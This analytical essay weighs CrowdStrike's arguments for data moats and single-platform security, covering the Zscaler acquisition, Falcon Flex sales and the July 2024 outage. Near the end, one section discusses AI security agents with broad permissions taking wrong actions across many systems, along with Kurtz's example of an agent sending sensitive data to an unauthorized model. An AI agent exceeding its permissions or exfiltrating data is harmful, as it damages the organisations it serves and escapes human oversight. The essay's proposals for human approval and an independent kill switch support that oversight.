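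Much security work isn't that urgent. Hugging Face's staff investigated July's break-in with a general open-weight model, and CrowdStrike lets customers build agents in Falcon using their own OpenAI and Anthropic licenses. CrowdStrike's engineers also use tuned frontier models when an agent has to reason across many kinds of evidence. For now, frontier labs are suppliers to CrowdStrike, and Kurtz said on the August call that an unnamed lab had also expanded its use of Falcon in a deal worth at least $10 million a year.

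Established security vendors look like a more immediate threat to the moat. Microsoft wrote in its *Digital Defense Report* (2025) that it processes more than 100 trillion signals a day, while CrowdStrike counts "trillions" of events. The totals can't be compared because the two companies count different things, but Microsoft clearly has plenty of data. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks also sell endpoint sensors and managed services whose analysts judge alerts.

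Kurtz argues that data has to be well labeled and in one place. He told theCUBE that companies which assemble their products through large acquisitions are practicing "digital taxidermy". The result looks alive, "but it's Frankenstein underneath". CrowdStrike adds that no other vendor combines an elite managed service with the same scale, integrated telemetry and exclusive focus on security. Its larger rivals have some version of each of these except the exclusive focus. CrowdStrike does seem to have a head start in labeled data, but the value of that head start depends on how quickly additional data stops helping and how long old data stays useful.

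### Shrinking returns and changing attacks

Additional training data usually helps less and less. Joel Hestness and colleagues measured this for translation, speech recognition and other tasks in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). Within a broad range of dataset sizes, errors fell by about the same percentage each time the amount of data doubled. If, for illustration, each doubling removed 10% of a security model's errors, a vendor with four times as much data as its rival would make 81 errors for every 100 of the rival's. Customers would value that difference, but it would hardly protect the vendor from competition.

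Charlotte AI's steady 98% would fit this pattern, but it could also be steady because experts sometimes disagree with each other, which limits how often any system can agree with them.

Rare attacks are the best reason to think that size still matters. A vendor with 100 examples of a common password-stealing trick learns little from the next one. But if only a handful of organizations have faced a new technique, the vendor with the most sensors is the most likely to have seen it, and a single example could be very valuable. Kurtz's remark on CNBC that a security product has to be right the first time it encounters a threat points to these cases. Buyers can learn almost nothing about them from an average accuracy figure.

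Old data can also mislead when attackers change their methods. Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues studied this in *TESSERACT* (2019), using about 129,000 Android apps from a three-year period. Earlier researchers had reported scores of up to 0.99 out of 1 for programs that recognize malicious apps, but some had trained them on apps newer than the ones in the test, which is impossible in real use. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained the programs on older apps and tested them on later ones, with a realistic share of malware, performance was much worse and tended to decline as the months passed.

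This evidence comes from apps, and the behavior Falcon watches for probably changes more slowly. Attackers can rewrite a malicious file in minutes, but most still need to steal credentials and move to other machines. Even so, CrowdStrike acknowledges in its December 2025 post that without continuous correction an AI agent's accuracy "will inevitably drift".

Attackers also move to places where defenders collect less data. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, said at Fal.Con 2025 that once security software had made laptops a hard target, attackers "didn't try really hard to get around that" and turned to stolen identities and unmanaged devices (SiliconANGLE, *Three insights you might have missed from theCUBE’s coverage of CrowdStrike Fal.Con*, 2025). An unmanaged device has no Falcon sensor, so CrowdStrike's largest dataset covers the machines that attackers increasingly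 avoid. The company now sells identity protection and collects login data, but its archive of that data is presumably younger.

Kurtz's claim to be a net data *creator* is his best reply here, because a company that records new attacks every day can keep retraining its models. But it is in tension with his claim that the data is a moat. If recent data matters most, fifteen years of archives are worth less than he suggests, and a rival with a similar number of sensors could catch up within a few years. If the archives keep their value, the head start is real, but creating new data is less of an advantage. The archives probably keep some of their value, since an analyst's reasoning about a 2016 intrusion may still be instructive even though the list of addresses the intruder used is almost certainly worthless.

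### A defense that needs no customer data

Some defenses don't have to learn from past attacks. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it found. Anthropic described the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

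Such a proof shows mathematically that a program will behave in a stated way on every input the proof covers. Another program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. One set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V, an open chip design, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Attackers often exploit memory errors to take control of a machine. Experts used to need years to write such proofs, and verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

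None of this requires telemetry, labels or sensors. A proof also holds against attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as the code stays the same and the proof's assumptions are true. Charlotte AI, by contrast, needs continual correction to stay at 98%. Kurtz's premise that defensive AI is only as good as its security data is wrong for the kinds of flaw that proofs cover.

But a proof covers only the property somebody thought to state. Even if a library has no memory errors, an intruder with a valid password can still log in and take a company's files, which is Kurtz's point about stolen credentials. Proofs and telemetry therefore deal with largely different problems. If proofs become common and software flaws become scarce, intruders will probably rely even more on stolen logins, and records of how real employees behave will become more useful.

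## The case for one platform and the objections to it

An intruder using a stolen password may leave only weak signs, spread across several products. The login system records a sign-in from an unusual city, a cloud service records a large download, and the laptop records an unfamiliar command. Each of these products may come from a different company. Kurtz's fourth premise, that one platform is the best place to gather security data and act on it, mainly addresses this problem.

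### Why joined records help

Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an intruder is using a particular employee's account. Suppose that each of the three signs is ten times as likely during an attack as on an ordinary day, and that the signs are independent. One sign raises the odds of an attack from 1:9,999 to 10:9,999, or a chance of about 0.1%. A second sign raises the chance to about 1%, and a third to about 9%. A 0.1% chance is too low to investigate, but a 9% chance is worth a phone call to the employee.

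Combining the signs greatly reduces an analyst's workload. If each sign appears in half of attacks and on 5% of ordinary days, then in a million employee-days, 100 of which involve an attack, an analyst who sees only login records has about 50,000 suspicious days to check, and 50 of them are real attacks. An analyst who can see all three signs and checks only the days when they appear together has about 140 to check, and 12 or 13 are real attacks. The other 87 or so attacks don't show all three signs, so it is better to rank cases by their combined evidence than to require all three.

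The value of combining the three signs depends heavily on how independent they are. An employee on a business trip may sign in from a new city, download files for a meeting and run an unfamiliar program to connect from the hotel. If the three signs always appeared together, on business trips and in attacks alike, they would tell an analyst no more than one sign does, and the chance would stay at 0.1%.

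### Whether this takes one vendor

The calculation needs records that refer to the same person at the same time, in a form that software can compare. The records can come from any vendor's products. A SIEM can combine records from many vendors, and shared data formats make this easier. CrowdStrike itself was an early supporter of one such format, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, in 2022.

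CrowdStrike's partnership with Zscaler is a good test because the two companies combined their data for years while they were separate. Zscaler sells zero trust network security, which checks whether a user or program may reach a particular resource, wherever the connection comes from. Zscaler (2024) announced that Falcon would send it signals about active security incidents, which it would use to decide whom to let through, so a warning from a laptop could already affect what that laptop could reach on the network. The industry analyst Kerravala (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike's Zscaler deal is a $44B vote for platformization* that the companies had 16 product integrations and more than 2,000 shared customers by November 2026. He favors platforms but concedes that the pair had in some ways been the strongest argument against them.

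Kurtz now says this arrangement wasn't enough. "A partnership integrates separate products. One company integrates everything," he told analysts (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On CrowdStrike’s ‘Watershed’ Zscaler Acquisition Deal*). He also said attackers exploit "the seams and the gaps" between companies' integrations. Kerravala agrees, and defines a real platform as one dataset, one agent and one policy engine, so that a detection on a laptop automatically changes what the network allows.

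Seams between products certainly exist. For example, two vendors may identify the same employee differently, or one may change its software and break the connection. But one company owning both products doesn't remove a seam until engineers have rebuilt them, and good integrations can remove some seams between different vendors' products. The best evidence for Kurtz's claim would be a set of intrusions that got past Falcon and Zscaler because the two were separate products.

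Ownership has a clearer benefit for training models. Kurtz says CrowdStrike's SafeMind models will also learn from Zscaler's network data after the purchase. Partners often share the alerts a customer needs today, but they are less willing to share records that a competitor could use to build a model.

The evidence so far supports the weaker version of the fourth premise, that defenders should bring their data together. It gives less support to platform consolidation.

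### The Zscaler deal

CrowdStrike announced on November 23, 2026 that it had agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in stock. Eddy and Walker (2026), in *CrowdStrike-Zscaler deal reshapes cybersecurity market*, call it the biggest cybersecurity acquisition on record, ahead of Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz. Zscaler's shareholders would receive 1.135 CrowdStrike shares for each of their own, worth about 34% more than Zscaler's previous closing price. Both boards have approved the deal, but regulators and Zscaler's shareholders have not. The companies expect to complete it between August 2027 and January 2028.

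The main reason they gave is AI agents, which run on a device and then cross the network to reach data, models and other agents. Kurtz gave the example of an agent that takes sensitive data from a laptop and sends it to an unauthorized AI model. Falcon would detect the activity on the laptop, Zscaler would track where the data was going, and the combined product would have "one detection, one decision, and one kill switch".

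CrowdStrike also has a commercial reason to favor one platform. It plans to sell its own products and Zscaler's under a single contract, which would give it a way to reach about 8,000 Zscaler customers that buy nothing from it today, according to *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* (Otto, 2026). Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, told Otto that the company wants to be "the operating system of security". He denied that it was telling customers to use no other vendor and said other companies could still build tools that work with Falcon.

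Kurtz had mocked rivals' large acquisitions as "digital taxidermy", but he is now buying Zscaler in the largest acquisition in the industry's history. He can reply that the two companies already know each other's products, and he says AI speeds up integration. But much smaller purchases have taken a long time to integrate. The research firm Forrester, in *CrowdStrike Acquires SaaS Security Specialist Adaptive Shield*, expected CrowdStrike to need at least 18 to 24 months to fully integrate Adaptive Shield, and wrote that Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro and Wiz had all struggled to build a single platform. If Zscaler took as long, customers would get the finished product between early 2029 and early 2030, by which time attackers' AI will have changed a great deal.

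Analysts at the research firm Omdia see more advantages than possible difficulties in CrowdStrike's deal with Zscaler, according to LeMagIT's *Avec Zscaler, CrowdStrike se transforme en colosse*. *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026), from the investment site 24/7 Wall St., lists dilution of existing shareholders, regulatory review and integration as risks.

Customers who use Zscaler with a sensor from one of CrowdStrike's rivals worry instead about whether a Zscaler owned by CrowdStrike will work equally well with other companies' products. The consultancy Everest Group raised a similar concern in *Reshaping the MDR Market* when Zscaler bought Red Canary, a company that monitors customers' systems for them. Everest warned that Red Canary's customers might come under pressure to adopt Zscaler's platform even if they relied on competing tools, including CrowdStrike's.

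### How Kurtz sells consolidation

CrowdStrike encourages customers to consolidate mainly through a contract called Falcon Flex. A customer commits to spending a set amount and can then switch on modules as it needs them, without negotiating separate purchases. Because the modules share one sensor, the customer often has nothing new to install. A customer that wants more than it has committed to signs a larger contract, which CrowdStrike calls a "re-Flex". Kurtz describes Flex as "the commercial harness to enable customer success in the agentic era", and each of the company's ten largest deals in the quarter that ended in July 2026 used it, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Is ‘Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer’ For AI Era*.

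Flex has been very good for sales. On the August 2026 earnings call, CrowdStrike reported that customers who convert from standard subscriptions increase their annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of their contracts, by more than 40% on average. The first re-Flex comes about eight months later and adds another 25%. A customer paying $1 million a year who followed both averages would end up paying $1.75 million. Accounts that have adopted Flex were worth $2.29 billion a year, about 39% of the company's total. CrowdStrike's *Current Report* (2026), filed the same day, states that 51% of subscription customers use at least six modules and 26% use at least eight.

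A customer whose CrowdStrike spending rises 40% may still spend less overall. If a company pays CrowdStrike $400,000 more but cancels $600,000 of other vendors' products, it saves $200,000. Flex also may not have caused the increase, since customers who already planned to buy more are the most likely to convert.

CrowdStrike's customers seem happy. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s post-Mythos surge* (2026) describes interviews by the research company Qualitate, in which customers spoke of fewer tools, faster installation and lower costs. None of the 217 customers polled from early July onward intended to leave. One satisfied customer still complained of an "OEM tax", the yearly rise in the bill under a three-year Flex contract.

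Satisfaction or the difficulty of leaving could explain why nobody plans to leave. A company that uses Falcon only on its laptops can replace it with another sensor, but one that also uses it for logins, cloud security and its SIEM would have to replace all of them, probably while still relying on them for defense. How much a vendor can raise prices without losing customers depends partly on how hard it is to switch.

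### Whether consolidated customers suffer fewer breaches

These numbers show that customers buy more modules and like the result, but they don't measure security. Customers might do both simply because one product is easier to manage than ten. Similarly, SiliconANGLE writes that CrowdStrike still has to show that broader telemetry leads to better detection, less analyst fatigue and faster containment.

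Comparing breach rates between companies that consolidate and those that don't could mislead in either direction. Companies that consolidate may have larger budgets and better staff, so they might suffer fewer breaches whatever they bought. Others consolidate because they have just had a breach, and may still have the weaknesses that caused it. Better monitoring also finds intrusions that would have been missed, so a company's count of breaches could rise after it became safer.

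A better study would follow similar companies before and after they consolidated, and count serious losses, which are hard to overlook. Cyber insurers are well placed to do this because they can ask customers which products they use and later see what they claim for. The study would also have to separate the effect of consolidation from the effect of the vendor's quality. If companies that moved everything to Falcon had fewer breaches, the reason could be Falcon's good sensor, and they might have done just as well combining that sensor with other vendors' products.

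### The July 2024 outage

On July 19, 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks relied on many of those that crashed.

CrowdStrike explained the error in a root-cause report that August. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon's sensor, but at the time its small content files, which describe new kinds of attack, went to everyone at once. In February 2024 CrowdStrike had introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because the early rules accepted anything in the 21st field, but the July file contained a rule that checked it. CrowdStrike's validation software was written to expect 21 values, so it passed the file.

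When the sensor looked for the missing value, it read memory outside the permitted area. An ordinary program that does this usually closes, but Falcon's sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows itself crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines stuck in this loop often couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

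Kurtz apologized on television the same day and stressed that a defective update, not a cyberattack, had caused the crashes. CrowdStrike added checks on the number of fields and on what the sensor may read. It also began releasing content files in stages, gave customers more control over when they receive them, and hired outside companies to review its code. These changes are sensible, and a staged release would probably have limited the damage in July 2024.

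They make a faulty update less likely, but every vendor will eventually make a mistake, and the concentration objection is about how many machines then fail together. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and each vendor has a 2% chance per year of releasing an update that disables every machine running its sensor. The company can use one vendor for all its machines or split them evenly between two vendors whose mistakes are independent.

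| | One vendor | Two vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of machines disabled per year | 200 | 200 |
| Chance that at least some machines fail | 2% | about 4% |
| Chance that all machines fail | 2% | 0.04% |

Splitting the machines between two vendors makes a total outage 50 times rarer, but it makes some kind of outage about twice as likely and doesn't reduce the expected number of failures. A hospital that can treat emergencies with half its computers is much better off with the split, but it has to split the machines within each department. If the laboratory used one vendor and the emergency room the other, either failure could stop treatment, and the hospital would be worse off than with a single vendor. It would also need staff who could run both products, and an intruder could look for the weaker one.

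The outage is a weaker argument against buying many modules from one vendor. Machines running only CrowdStrike's endpoint protection crashed just like those running ten modules, because both had the sensor. Buying login protection from another company would not have kept them running. Consolidation matters more for recovery. If the same platform also controls logins and network access, a single fault could disable both the machines and the systems that staff need to repair them. The Zscaler purchase could increase this risk, depending on how separate CrowdStrike keeps the two products' underlying systems.

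### When the platform can act by itself

Analysts at theCUBE's research group extended this objection to AI in a SiliconANGLE article shortly before CrowdStrike's 2026 conference. They argued that each step toward consolidation gives Falcon more context and better data but also gives its AI more authority, so an error can spread further. They identified three ways this could happen. A bad update could reach every machine, as in 2024. An error in shared data or policies could affect several modules at once. An AI agent with broad permissions could take a wrong action across many systems within seconds.

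The article is mostly favorable to CrowdStrike, and its publisher discloses that many of the companies it covers sponsor theCUBE or are research clients. TheCUBE also had a paid partnership with events where Kurtz spoke. These ties are a reason to discount the praise, but they make the warning more credible, because a publisher has little to gain from criticizing a business partner.

A security agent might wrongly flag a company's payroll program as malicious. If the agent can only recommend an action, an analyst loses a few minutes. If it controls every laptop, it can shut the program down everywhere, and if it also controls the network, it can block the connections staff would use to restore the program. Kurtz's "one kill switch" would stop payroll as quickly as it would stop a rogue agent.

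Staged rollout, the remedy CrowdStrike adopted after 2024, is harder to use here. A company can send an update to 1% of machines and wait an hour, but Kurtz's second premise is that defenders have no time to wait. One compromise is to let an agent isolate a few machines immediately and require a person's approval for anything larger. That would contain most mistakes, but it would slow the response to an attack that had already spread widely.

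The analysts wanted CrowdStrike to publish how often its agents take bad actions, how long it takes to reverse them, and the largest number of systems that one action can affect. They said Kurtz had credibly explained on the August call how Falcon contains customers' AI agents, but that they had heard much less about containing a failure that starts inside Falcon. They also recommended a kill switch independent of the platform, so that customers could stop Falcon's own agents.

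### Kurtz's interest in his own argument

Kurtz's company earns more when customers consolidate, which reduces how much his recommendation should count as evidence. Suppose there is a 99% chance that he would recommend a single platform if it were best for customers, and a 95% chance that he would recommend it if it weren't. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a single platform is best should move only to about 51% after hearing him. His financial interest doesn't make his argument false, and his reasons and data can still be persuasive because other people can check them.

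Agreement among vendors adds little support for the same reason. Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, has long argued that only platforms can protect everything an attacker might target, and Kerravala credits another rival, Fortinet, with introducing the idea. Each of these companies sells its own platform, so it has reason to recommend platforms whether or not they protect customers better, just as the three signs on the business trip appear together whether or not there is an attack.

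In February 2024 Arora cut Palo Alto's financial forecast to fund its platform strategy, and the shares fell 28% in a day. His willingness to cut the forecast is good evidence that he expected customers to buy a platform. The share price later recovered, which suggests he was right about demand, but investors reward sales, so the price is weak evidence of whether a platform prevents breaches.

Jay Chaudhry, Zscaler's founder and chief executive, has argued both sides. After the 2024 outage, he said customers wanted consolidation but not if it "makes them dependent on a single vendor", quoted in Constellation Research's *Enterprise security customers conundrum*. He was then looking for customers whom the outage had made nervous about CrowdStrike. Two years later, while selling his company to CrowdStrike, he said the combined platform would offer "far superior protection". AI agents have spread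 since 2024, so he may have changed his mind for good reasons. But his position matched his commercial interest both times, and his 2024 objection still applies to CrowdStrike, which he is about to join.

Kurtz has also said, more modestly, that "there isn't one platform to rule the world". He said this when CrowdStrike had no large network security business and needed partners that did, so the point was easier for him to concede than it would be today.

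CrowdStrike is more cautious in its filings. In its August 2026 results, Kurtz said "the Falcon is soaring", while the list of risks in the same document began with the July 2024 update. CrowdStrike also listed possible defects in its products and the difficulty of integrating acquisitions. Most public companies publish warnings like these to protect themselves from lawsuits, so CrowdStrike would include the general ones whether or not Kurtz privately doubted his argument. The warning about July 2024 is more informative because it refers to something that happened.

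Forrester was blunter about vendors' motives in *Zscaler Snatches Up Red Canary*, writing that whether an acquisition is better for customers "rarely factors into the equation". *The Tech Exec’s Guide To Decoding Cybersecurity Vendor Performance*, also from Forrester, advises buyers to assess the risk of depending on one vendor and to ask for evidence of success from organizations similar to their own. Such organizations are better sources than Kurtz, Arora or Chaudhry, because they would probably complain if the platform had failed.
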